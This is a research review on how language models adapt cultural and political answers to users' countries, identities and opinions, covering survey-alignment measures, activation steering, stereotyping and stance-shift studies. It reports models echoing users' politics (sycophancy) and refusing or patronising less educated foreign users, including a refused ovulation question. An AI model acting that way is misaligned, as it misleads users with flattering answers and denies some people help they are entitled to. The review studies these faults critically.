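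Suppose a question has four ordered options, chosen by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of people respectively. The model's default answer is option 1, which is zero, one, two and three steps from those groups' answers, an average of 2.0 steps per person. The largest possible number of steps is three, so the distance is 2.0 / 3 = 0.667. With a country in the prompt, the model chooses option 3, which averages 0.8 steps from people's answers, so the distance is 0.8 / 3 = 0.267. Directional alignment is the decrease in distance, 0.667 − 0.267 = 0.40.

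No single answer to this question can have a distance below 0.267. Even option 4, the most popular, has a distance of 0.333 because it is further from the people at the other end of the scale. The distance can be zero only if everyone agrees, so some of what remains after prompting is disagreement among people, which no prompt can remove.

The table gives the average directional alignment for each model and prompt.

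| Model | Translation only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How do you think someone from… would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting worked best for every model except Claude, whose results hardly depended on how the prompt named the country. GPT-5.4's forecasts closed about a fifth of the original distance. Gemini scored slightly higher, but it gave usable answers to only 79% of the forecasting questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4, so the two scores don't cover quite the same questions.

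The "I am from…" column is the most important for a chat assistant. Telling GPT-5.4 the user's country shifted its answers by 0.166 on average, or half a step on a four-option scale, but brought them only 0.007 closer to the survey answers, because shifts towards people's views and away from them almost cancelled out. Much of the 0.166 shift may come from the language, because the researchers compared answers in languages such as Arabic with a baseline in English, and translation alone shifted GPT-5.4's answers by 0.137.

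The prompt never asks the model to adapt, and its last line tells the model to choose the option closest to "your view", so a model that ignored the user's country would have followed the instructions. It would therefore be unfair to call the 0.007 a failed attempt at adaptation. It is worrying, though, that GPT-5.4 changed its answers when told only the user's country without making them much more representative, even though it could get much closer to what people there think when asked for a forecast.

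### Where the gains are

Forecasts improved most for countries whose people differ from the models' defaults in obvious ways. Jordan had the largest gain with three of the four models, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also had large gains. GPT-5.4's forecasts improved by only 0.025 for the United States, 0.018 for Canada and 0.010 for Britain, and Qwen's forecasts for these three countries moved further from the survey results. Small differences between similar countries seem harder to get right than large ones, which fits Tao and colleagues' finding that prompting worsened a good match with Finland.

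How much naming a country helps depends as much on the topic as on the country. Answers about religion improved most in all four models, and GPT-5.4 roughly reproduced the real ordering of countries on this topic, with Arab countries well above the world average and China, Canada and Great Britain well below. Answers about gender roles also improved in several models, but less reliably. GPT-5.4 portrayed Argentines and Canadians as too egalitarian relative to the rest of the world, and the British as not egalitarian enough.

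Naming a country made answers about trust in institutions and democracy only slightly more accurate, or made them worse. GPT-5.4 predicted that Indians would be much more trusting than they are, and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models do well where the differences between countries are "socially legible". The web is full of statements about which countries are religious, while trust in the courts or the police depends on how those institutions work and what has happened recently. An assistant could easily sound well informed about religion in a user's country but guess wrongly what she thinks of her government.

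The same team tested three models built for particular languages, Jais on Arabic, YandexGPT on Russian and Airavata on Hindi, and none beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at forecasting. On Hindi questions about India, Airavata scored 0.031 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.093. Jais's Arabic forecasts moved away from the survey. The three models are much smaller than GPT-5.4 and Gemini, so these results are weak evidence of what a large local model could do.

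### Asking in the user's own language

Writing in a country's language does not reliably bring an assistant's answers closer to the views of people there. In 2023 Durmus and colleagues found that answers to questions in Russian were still closer to American and European opinion than to Russian opinion. In a later study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, Arabic prompts raised the share of GPT-3.5's answers that exactly matched Egyptians' from 23% to 29%, but lowered it for LLaMA-2-Chat, which was trained mainly on English text. Sukiennik and colleagues found that using a country's own language usually helped, with exceptions. In a more recent test by Wedgwood and colleagues, translation alone barely helped Gemini and made the other three models slightly worse. *One Model, Many Morals*, a 2025 study of moral dilemmas, found that models' judgements change with the language but only partly match established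 cultural patterns.

A language rarely belongs to one culture, which is part of the difficulty. A question in Spanish could come from Argentina, Colombia or Mexico. But models also fail to use cultural information they have learned. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, give the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. Asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange, but it answered green when the question mentioned Japan.

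A broader test used questions that had an American answer and a local one, such as which of two names is more likely "here". Seven models answered in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali with no country stated, and in English after "I live in" and the name of a country. The English version with the country usually did better by more than 10 percentage points, and in one case by 68. Starting the prompt with a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed most of the difference.

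These questions are about local facts and habits and usually have a right answer, so doing well on them doesn't imply that the model's answers would reflect people's values. When the researchers asked for short stories 30 times, naming the country also made the stories more alike and more stereotyped.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

If naming a country in the prompt is too crude, developers can try fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on selected examples. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, had a Llama model answer about 13,000 questions with and without instructions to answer as someone from each of 18 countries. They kept the answers that changed and trained the model on them. Its score on the World Values Survey rose from 66.2 to between 67.3 and 68.0 out of 100. The small gain is unsurprising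 because the training data were the model's own guesses about each country. Training on real survey answers adds new information, but *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) notes that the resulting models do less well on questions they haven't seen.

A soft prompt is a short string of numbers that takes the place of words at the start of the input. It need not correspond to any readable text, and using it leaves the model unchanged. In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) searched for soft prompts that would bring a model's answers to Hofstede's survey closer to a country's published scores. They began with seven candidates, had the model answer the survey with each, kept the candidates that came closest, and recombined and altered them for up to 50 rounds. They did this for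 four small models and four countries: Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India.

On Hofstede's survey, which the researchers had used to choose the soft prompts, those prompts beat ordinary ones for 15 of the 16 pairs of model and country. On the World Values Survey, a few hand-written examples of the culture did better than the soft prompts for 9 of the 16 pairs, including all four for Saudi Arabia. Some of the improvement on Hofstede's survey therefore came from fitting the prompts to that survey.

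Activation steering changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text as the model processes it. Researchers can average the activations for prompts that mention a culture, subtract the average for prompts that don't, and add the difference to the model's activations when it answers a new question. This pushes the model towards the culture without mentioning it in the prompt. According to Veselovsky and colleagues, stories lost variety when the prompt named the country, but steered stories kept it and were less stereotyped.

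Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, used a more selective version. They split the activations into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. For example, one feature shared by Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey responded to olives and olive oil. They then strengthened the features most characteristic of the target country. On creative writing tasks with their best-performing model, steering produced the more culturally faithful text in 48% of comparisons, the prompt "I am from [country]" did so in 24%, and the rest were ties. The gains varied by country. Steering won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand but only 5 for Egypt, where the prompt won 11.

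Steering a model's values is harder than steering the local detail in its answers, because changes in one value tend to bring changes in others. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tried to move three small models along the two axes of the cultural map. They used dilemmas instead of survey questions, for example whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. Steering combined with a detailed country prompt brought the models closest to the survey positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. But steering alone also moved a model 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other axis for every unit along the intended one.

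The two axes are also correlated among real countries, so the models may have learned a genuine pattern. That pattern is still a problem for an assistant whose user is both devout and strongly in favour of free expression. The most steerable model also became less accurate under the combined method, with its score on a general-knowledge test falling from 61% to 53%.

Steering also requires access to a model's internals. Developers and anyone running an open model have that access, but someone using a commercial chatbot can only write a prompt.

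### Does a closer match serve the user?

All these methods try to match the views of a country's people, and it is not obvious that chat assistants should. Wedgwood and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether high alignment is desirable. One of the Pew questions in Durmus and colleagues' set is whether men make better business executives than women. If most people in a user's country say that men do, a forecast of their answers should report that, but repeating the opinion would be bad advice to a user deciding whether to promote a woman on her team.

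A survey answer may also be a poor guide to behaviour. Tao and colleagues note that people's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with what they do, but that the same can't be assumed of a model. A model might choose the "Jordanian" option on a questionnaire and then write the same wedding speech it would have written with no country named. Even among people the link is imperfect. Dang and colleagues compared the survey answers of 65 Vietnamese respondents with their choices in matching dilemmas and found a significant relationship for only six of the ten values.

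Values are only part of culture. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, note that a model could endorse hierarchy on a questionnaire and still write a blunt email to the boss. They had GPT-4.5 translate five American workplace emails into Japanese. The prompt was either a plain translation request, one that named a Japanese colleague as the recipient, or one that also explained Japanese business etiquette. Fifty native speakers rated the tone and how likely they would be to do what the email asked. The researchers conclude that culturally tailored prompts can improve the cultural fit of the translations. Tailoring has a clear purpose here because the sender wants someone else to receive the message well, and the content of the request stays the same.

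Most attempts to judge longer answers, including those by Khanuja and colleagues and by Masoud and colleagues, use LLM judges instead of people from the culture. This is a weakness, because a judge with the same Western defaults as the model being tested may score answers highly for conspicuous signs of a country that someone who lives there would find overdone.

One study of child safety, *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), did ask people from the countries concerned. Raters in four countries compared Qwen-3.6-27B with KidLlama, a children's model tuned with country-specific rules. Raters in all four preferred KidLlama, including in 69% of comparisons in Pakistan. However, raters also preferred it in a general test of response quality, so it may have won because it was better at talking to children. Raters within a country often disagreed with one another.

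The most direct test would have people ask an assistant their own questions and rate its answers without knowing whether it had been told their country. None of these studies did this. Even that test might not give a clear result, because raters may disagree about what suits a culture. In *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), 39 native speakers of English, French or Chinese judged whether cultural details in AI-written stories were relevant to their own surroundings. Agreement between raters was 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

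## Does tailoring by group label stereotype the individual?

Tailoring by group label means answering a user as if they hold the view most common in their group. Even an assistant that matched a country's survey answers perfectly could be wrong about the individual user, because those answers show only what people there tend to think.

Suppose 70% of a group hold some view. An assistant that assumes every member holds it will be wrong about 30% of them. Across ten issues with the same 70/30 split, it will be wrong on an average of three issues per person. The people it misjudges may differ from issue to issue. If people's views on the ten issues were unrelated, it would be right on all ten for only about 3% of the group (0.7¹⁰).

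Real opinions are more closely related than that, but a label still doesn't determine them. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) analysed a Pew survey and found that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

If an assistant has to guess a user's view and knows only her group, the group's majority view is its best guess. Group information helps a little. In *Necessary for What?* (2026), a test of eleven models, adding a survey respondent's own demographic details improved predictions of that person's answers for eight models and worsened them for one. Adding details that didn't belong to the respondent worsened predictions for eight. But a chatbot doesn't usually have to guess, because it can ask the user or give an answer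 that doesn't depend on her opinions. Guessing by group also leads to repeated errors about the people who differ most from their group.

### Pulled towards the average

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether profiles help a model match the individual or only the group. Seven models answered 55 questions from the World Values Survey, with and without details about each of 1,000 respondents, such as age, education, occupation and continent. Adding these details brought five models' answers closer to the respondents' own. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation rose from 0.584 to 0.613.

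The researchers then checked how often the model's answers were closer to the centre of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. With a profile, GPT-5.1's answers were closer 81% of the time, compared with about half the time for answers from another member of the same group.

Some of this is unavoidable. Anyone who knows only a person's age, job and continent will do best by guessing near the average for such people, so a high figure doesn't show that the model is reasoning badly. Five of the seven models also exaggerated the differences between groups, which is harder to excuse.

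When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a simulated conversation about careers or investments, GPT-5.1's figure fell from 81% to 32%. They suggest that assistants remember a user's conversations instead of demographic labels. However, GPT-5.1's correlation with the person's own answers also fell, to 0.539 after the career conversations and 0.574 after the investment ones. Both are lower than with no information, so the model's answers moved away from the group's without getting closer to the individual's.

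### A narrow picture of the group

A model may also portray the group inaccurately. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) told four models to speak as a member of one of 16 groups, such as Black women or people with impaired vision. They compared the models' answers with those of 3,200 human participants, which included both real members' answers and outsiders' imitations of them.

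The models often sounded more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 talked about being unable to see the crowds at the border properly. When models were asked what life in America is like for the group, their answers as a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons, and their answers as a White person were closer in 23 of 24. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because online text rarely states its author's identity, so a phrase like "a White person" often comes from someone else describing the group.

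The models also flattened groups, giving answers that varied much less than those of real members. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Models are trained to produce likely text, which favours a group's most common views. Making GPT-4's word choices more random didn't fix this, because its answers became incoherent before they varied in meaning as much as people's did.

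Liu and colleagues tested how seven models simulate people whose views don't fit their label, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. They gave each model a group and an opinion, asked for statements that such a person would agree with, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each statement supported the opinion. When the opinion was unusual for the group, the models expressed it 9.7 percentage points less often. The gap was largest in politics, where the models expressed the given opinion 92.5% of the time for typical combinations and 75.9% for unusual ones. Even though the prompt stated the opinion, the models sometimes wrote the stereotypical one instead. A chatbot could likewise follow a real user's political label over her stated opinion.

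Stereotypes can appear in a model's reasoning too. Yang and colleagues had models label posts while playing different personas and pick out the words that justified each label. Eleven of the 21 personas made Mistral-Medium's labels significantly more accurate, but no persona significantly improved any model's choice of words. One post joked that white South Africans "look corporate" in their swimming costumes. GPT-OSS called it hate speech when playing someone with higher education, offensive when playing a left-winger or someone with no formal education, and normal when playing a right-winger. It wrote its explanation in broken grammar when playing the person with no formal education.

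On two other tasks, the researchers could compare each persona with real annotators of the same age group and ethnicity. Personas did not significantly improve the match with those people's labels, and sometimes made it worse.

All three studies used model personas, so they don't show how often such crude associations affect the advice a model gives a user.

### Guessing the group from hints

A model can apply a group label that the user never stated. Neplenbroek and colleagues built artificial conversations in which a simulated user either gave an identity or didn't, then spent six turns on either neutral subjects or ones stereotypically linked to a group. They trained a classifier to infer the user's group from the model's internal activations. When a user who had not mentioned race discussed things like miso soup, the classifier labeled the user "Asian" from Gemma's activations 98.8% of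 the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

These assumptions sometimes affected the answers. After one such conversation, the user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Stating an identity did not always help. When users gave their gender and then discussed subjects associated with another one, Gemma's answers to requests for advice or stories mentioned the wrong gender 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often.

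The team tried to correct this with activation steering, pushing the model's activations towards the identity the user had stated. This worked well, and by the end of the conversation the model rated the stated group as the most probable in more than 77% of cases, and in every case for many groups. Steering towards "no information" for users who had not stated an identity mostly failed, and the models' advice and stories mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

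*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports less alarming results. Models struggled to infer users' demographics from their conversations. Their answers in high-stakes scenarios often differed between groups, but not by much, and mainly because the groups had talked about different topics. Neplenbroek and colleagues filled their conversations with stereotypes and used small models, so their results are closer to a worst case. But a topic can have the same effect as a guess about identity. If one group asks about debt more often, and mentioning debt makes later advice more cautious, that group will get more cautious advice even if the model never infers who they are.

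### Worse answers for some users

A model may get a user's opinions wrong, and it may also give some users less accurate facts. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models a short biography of the user, followed by multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, the biographies differed in education and country but had the same hobbies and interests. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 school science questions that each model answered correctly.

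| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's performance hardly changed. Llama did worse with any biography, including the educated American's, so the extra text alone may have caused the drop. Claude's result is the most troubling, because neither country nor education made a large difference alone, but together they lowered its score by 26 percentage points.

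Across the experiments, Claude refused to answer less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% when given no biography. It declined to tell a man from a Russian village when ovulation occurs and suggested talking about fishing or old cars instead. The researchers judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking.

Some of Claude's replies suggest another explanation. Asked about investing, it answered in broken English that "in my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". It seems to have taken the biography as a description of itself and played a man who wouldn't know the answer. This is a different fault from looking down on the user, though he still gets no answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures.

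In February 2026, MIT News' *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* presented this as a finding about "leading AI models", but all three models date from 2024 or earlier. More recent tests in which the model is told the user's identity have found smaller effects. In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 that the user belonged to one of 18 groups. Its accuracy on questions about common misconceptions differed by up to 3.8% between groups. A classifier applied to its activations separated true answers from false ones equally well for every group, so the correct information seemed to be in the model but didn't always reach its answers. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), programs written for each of 18 user personas were less often correct than those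 written for an unidentified user. Only one of these drops, of 3.6%, was statistically significant, and identity mostly affected the style of the reply.

How well the user writes English seems to matter more. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.2 answered 85.7% of general-knowledge questions correctly in standard English, but 73.7% when they were phrased in the English of native French speakers and 68.8% in that of native Arabic speakers. The model may not be judging the user, since unusual phrasing can make a question harder to understand. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open models writing tasks phrased with varying fluency and found something closer to mirroring. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but their vocabulary and rhetorical quality followed the user's. Someone who asks for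 help with a letter because her English is weak may therefore get a worse letter than a fluent writer would.

### When the group is relevant

But an assistant that ignored a user's group to avoid stereotyping would sometimes give worse answers. A Muslim who asks whether she can eat a particular sweet needs to know if it contains pork gelatine. In India, the inheritance law that applies to a family depends partly on its religion, whatever its members believe. Some languages require a speaker to choose between formal and informal address, or to mark the listener's gender.

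Zhang, Chen and colleagues use a check that helps separate these cases from stereotyping. A language model decides whether removing each mention of identity from a question would change the information needed to answer it. This suggests a more general test, in which a group label is relevant if a correct or usable answer requires different information because of it. Using the label is stereotyping if it only adds a guess about what the person believes, likes or can understand.

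By this test, the inheritance question passes and the villager's question about ovulation fails, because the biology is the same for everyone. He might want a simpler explanation, but he can ask for one. The woman's question about where her grandmother should live is a mixed case. Living in India affects what home care costs and which law on supporting elderly parents applies, but it doesn't reveal whether she wants a joint family.

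A specific detail is often better than the group label. "Keeps kosher" is more useful for planning a meal than "Jewish", since many Jewish people don't keep kosher. When Wang and colleagues used personas only to get more varied answers, personality types, star signs or invented biographies produced at least as much variety as race, gender or age, so the demographic labels were unnecessary.

The test also assumes that the label is true. Suppose an assistant has inferred a user's religion from a recipe. A wrong guess would do little harm if she wants dinner ideas, but it could do her serious harm if she asks which inheritance law applies. The assistant should confirm her religion before answering the legal question.

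## Do models shift their political answers to match the user?

A model that guesses a user's politics may misjudge them, and it may also change the political position it takes. To test for such a change, researchers ask the same questions with and without an identity in the prompt and measure the stance shift, which is the difference in political position between the two sets of answers.

### "I am" and "You are"

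The best-known early test is *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Ethan Perez and colleagues, 2022). In its prompts, users described themselves before asking a question. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perez's team found that models repeatedly agreed with the answer the user preferred, and that training on human feedback could make this worse. Perez and colleagues called the behaviour sycophancy and warned that it could create echo chambers.

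In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) question whether that word fits political answers. They took 418 statements from the Wahl-o-Mat, an official German voting guide that compares people's answers with the parties'. Six commercial models had to answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" to each statement, first with no context and then with a description of a party's leader in parliament. One version of the description assigned this persona to the user ("I am") and the other to the model ("You are"). The researchers scored each model's agreement with each party from 0 to 100, giving half marks when only the model or only the party was neutral.

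When given a description of the leader of the conservative CDU-CSU, GPT-4o's agreement with that party rose by more than 24%, Command R+'s by more than 12% and Claude 3 Sonnet's by just over 2%. Claude's small increase doesn't necessarily mean that its answers were resistant to the description, because it often answered "neutral". When the researchers stopped giving half marks for neutral answers, its agreement with the parties fell by 36 to 40 points.

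Batzner and colleagues expected the models to adapt partly to "I am" prompts, which describe the user, and fully to "You are" prompts, which assign the model a role, but they found little difference between the two sets of answers. In a 2024 version of the paper, they reported that ChatGPT-3.5's agreement with the CDU-CSU rose from 54.7 to 63.4 with "I am" and to 67.8 with "You are". When the prompt presented the leader of the right-wing AfD as the user or as the model's role, ChatGPT-3.5 still agreed more with two other parties than with the AfD.

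Batzner and colleagues prefer the term "persona-based steerability" to "sycophancy", which implies flattering someone. The models gave much the same answers when they played the politician, with nobody to flatter, as when the user was described as the politician. A simpler explanation is that describing a conservative anywhere in the prompt makes conservative answers more likely. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, the same team adds that research on sycophancy has not examined how people perceive the answers.

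This is a fair objection to claims about why models shift their answers, but the user still gets an answer that matches their politics. The prompts were also unusual. When a message introduces its sender as Friedrich Merz, gives his party, birth year and profession, and demands one of three fixed answers, a model might reasonably take it as a request to fill in the questionnaire for him.

Newer models respond less uniformly to the two wordings. *Greener Than Humans?* tested three of them on German survey questions about the environment, using six professional roles such as chief financial officer. It scored the answers on two 10-point scales, one for emotional concern and one for beliefs, and measured how far each role moved them from the default. GPT-5.2's answers moved an average of 1.28 points when the model played the role and 0.74 when the user had it. Grok 4.1's answers also moved further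 when the model played the role (2.03 against 1.63), but Claude Sonnet 4.6's moved further when the user had it (1.93 against 1.68).

### What the user is and what the user thinks

A user can reveal her politics by stating her identity or her opinions. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of each separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had GPT-4.1 write 450 policy dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, each with a short news item that contained evidence for both sides. In one, a city raises its minimum wage, after which low-paid workers earn 20% more per hour and 12% of small businesses report moving to neighbouring areas. They asked 13 models for an opinion on each item in no more than 200 words.

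Every model did this under four conditions:

- **Baseline:** the model saw only the news item.
- **Identity only:** the system prompt also described the user as one of nine political types defined by Pew, ranging from "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives".
- **Opinion only:** the user's message argued passionately for one side without revealing an identity.
- **Identity and opinion:** the model received both a description of the user and an argument written in that user's voice.

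Three LLM judges scored each reply from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). The stance shift is their average score minus the baseline average for the same item.

All 13 models showed an identity-driven shift, moving towards the position they associated with the user's type even though the user had expressed no view on the item. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved furthest, by up to 9 points to the right for right-leaning types and up to 7 points to the left for left-leaning ones.

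Fu and colleagues call the description of the user an identity label, but it was a paragraph long, so the term makes the result sound more surprising than it is. For Faith and Flag Conservatives, the description covered the group's party, religion, main source of political news, and views on abortion, same-sex marriage and military strength. The system prompt also told the model that it was writing an analysis for a user with this background. All this leaves little for the model to infer and might cue it to adapt.

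When users stated opinions, most models moved towards the user's argument, but the models that moved most were not the ones that had responded most to identities. A model's susceptibility to each signal is the gap between its pull to the right and its pull to the left. Llama 3.3 had a gap of 10.3 for opinions and 4.6 for identities, and Mistral Small had gaps of 8.3 and 4.0. Kimi's gap was 15.8 for identities and −5.2 for opinions, meaning it moved away from the user's argument. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of susceptibility was −0.76, where −1 would mean the rankings were exactly reversed.

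Kimi would therefore seem hard to sway in a test that used only stated opinions. But the researchers put identities in the system prompt and opinions in the user's message, so the models may differ partly in how much weight they give to each location. When the researchers swapped the locations for 30 items, both effects remained significant. However, they tested only Qwen3-32B on identity and only Llama on opinion, and each model was already more susceptible to the signal it was tested on. The check shows that location is not the whole explanation, but it does not show that the correlation of −0.76 would remain after the swap.

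### When the label and the opinion disagree

When a user gave both her identity and her opinion, the model's answers usually shifted about as much as they did for whichever signal had the larger effect alone. The average size of the shift with both signals, ignoring direction, was 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, whereas adding the two separate shifts together would have given 6.6 to 10.5. The scale may explain part of this, since a reply that is already strongly one-sided has little room to move further.

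When a user's stated identity conflicted with their argument, some models followed the identity. When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" made a left-leaning argument, Kimi moved 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8. A conservative who asks such a model for help thinking through her support for a higher minimum wage could therefore get a reply that leans against it. Liu and colleagues had found a similar fault in role-play.

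These figures are among the weakest in the study. The judges agreed least when replies responded to both signals, with correlations between pairs of judges as low as 0.38. The arguments also seem flawed. GPT-4.1 had to write a left-leaning and a right-leaning argument in the voice of each political type, even when the position was unusual for that type. In one published example, the supposedly right-leaning argument about parental leave, written for a left-wing user, ends by calling for paid leave to be a right. If other arguments also leaned towards the type's usual view, some of the apparent conflicts between identity and opinion were not conflicts. Fu and colleagues had people check that the arguments without an identity took the intended side, but report no such check for the arguments written in a political type's voice.

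A more extreme identity did not always produce a larger shift. Six of the 13 models shifted less to the right for Faith and Flag Conservatives than for Committed Conservatives, who are closer to the centre. In these cases, the models tended to discuss the group from the outside instead of adopting its perspective.

### Would the user notice?

A shift is easier to spot if the reply is obviously one-sided, so the judges also flagged four kinds of bias: treating one position as the only defensible one, leaving out one side's facts or arguments, using loaded framing, and making moral judgements that went beyond the evidence. The table gives the percentage of replies flagged for each of the first two, averaged across the models.

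| What the model received | One position treated as the only defensible one | One side's facts or arguments left out |
|---|---|---|
| News item only | 18% | 9% |
| User's identity | 30% | 20% |
| User's opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that shifts driven by a user's identity are harder to detect, because the replies lean towards the user's side but look more balanced than replies to a stated opinion. The user also has less reason to suspect that the assistant is echoing her if she hasn't argued for anything. When she has only asked about a news item and her politics come from a stored profile, she may take the reply for an independent view.

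That conclusion is plausible, but the study did not ask readers what they noticed. An average increase from 9% to 20% is also substantial, and results varied widely between models. When Gemma 4 was told only the user's identity, the share of its replies on economic questions that left out one side's case rose from 8% to 52%. Those replies should not be especially hard to recognise as one-sided. The judges flagged loaded framing in most replies even in the baseline, so that flag does little to measure the user's influence.

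### Giving the model its own politics

A company might try to make its assistant steadier by giving it a political identity. Fu and colleagues tested this with five models, telling each to play a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona while the user's identity and opinion varied as before. The model's persona had a large effect on its stance. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it explained 24.9% of the variation in stance scores, compared with 6.4% for the user's identity and 5.7% for the user's opinion.

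The model's persona affected its starting point but hardly changed how far users could move it from there, explaining at most 1.3% of the variation in the size of the shift. An assistant told to play a centrist would start nearer the centre, then move towards a conservative user about as far as it would have without the persona. None of the personas included an instruction to give every user the same answer, so the experiment does not show whether such an instruction would work.

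### The chameleon index

In *LLMs are ideological chameleons* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026), Brazilian researchers Soares, de Almeida and colleagues found the same tendency with a much shorter description of the user. They tested 21 models in Portuguese on 56 pairs of opposing political statements, eight on each of seven topics. They either left the system prompt empty or used it to tell the model that its user identified with the left or the right. The models rated each statement from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (+2).

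For each pair, the researchers subtracted the rating of the left-leaning statement from that of the right-leaning one. The average over all pairs gives the model's position, from −4 (left) to +4 (right). The chameleon index adds up how far that position moves for each kind of user:

chameleon index = |position with left-wing user − default position| + |position with right-wing user − default position|

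Suppose a model's default position is −0.5, and it moves to −1.5 for a left-wing user and +1.5 for a right-wing user. The shifts are 1 and 2, so its index is 3 out of a possible 8. The formula ignores direction, so a model that moved away from its users, as Kimi did from stated opinions, could also score highly. That did not affect these results, because all 21 models moved towards the user.

By default, 20 of the models were left of the midpoint, but most crossed to the right with a right-wing user. The shifts were often larger than the differences between the models' default positions. Most models moved further for right-wing users than for left-wing ones, possibly because they started on the left. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5-nano had the highest indices. Model size, measured in parameters, did not predict a model's index, and making word choices more or less random had little effect.

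Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest index. Its position barely moved because it agreed with more than 90% of the statements whoever the user was, regularly including both sides of a pair, so its low index is poor evidence of independence.

Answers about the economy and security shifted most, while those about corruption, justice and democratic institutions shifted least. Soares and colleagues suggest that safety training may constrain what models say about institutions. Or the statements on these topics may have left less to disagree about. Nearly all the models agreed with most statements on corruption and justice, perhaps because both statements in those pairs condemned wrongdoing.

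Because the models gave only ratings, the study also provides no direct evidence of what a longer answer would include. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026), an article for the research agency that funded the study, reports that the models' responses omit facts that conflict with the user's view, but the experiment could not have shown this.

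### Signals in the question itself

A user who never mentions her politics can still reveal them by how she phrases a question. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues built a test, POLI-SHIFT, that compares the effects of three signals: politically loaded words, assumptions built into the question, and a biography of the user. They tested ten models on ten topics from American, British and Australian politics. The models answered on a five-point scale or in their own words, and three LLM judges rated the written answers on the same scale.

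To test the effect of loaded words, the researchers changed only the politically contested terms in a question, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". This moved answers by an average of 0.74 points towards the side that favours the term. It reversed which side the answer favoured in 16.9% of comparisons for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and in 4.2% for three commercial models. Almost all of the commercial models' reversals came from GPT-6 Luna's multiple-choice answers.

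Assumptions built into the question had a larger effect, averaging 1.14 points. For example, one version of a question about immigration might mention pressure on public services and the other economic growth. Part of this effect may be harmless, because an answer can acknowledge that immigration puts pressure on hospitals without taking a different position on how many people to admit. The five-point scale does not separate acknowledging the pressure from changing position.

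The results differed little between the three countries, but all are English-speaking democracies. The answer format mattered more. Loaded words usually had a larger effect in multiple-choice answers, and assumptions in written answers. A model's multiple-choice and written answers fell on the same side of an issue in only 71% of matched cases, so a questionnaire is an imperfect guide to what a chatbot would write.

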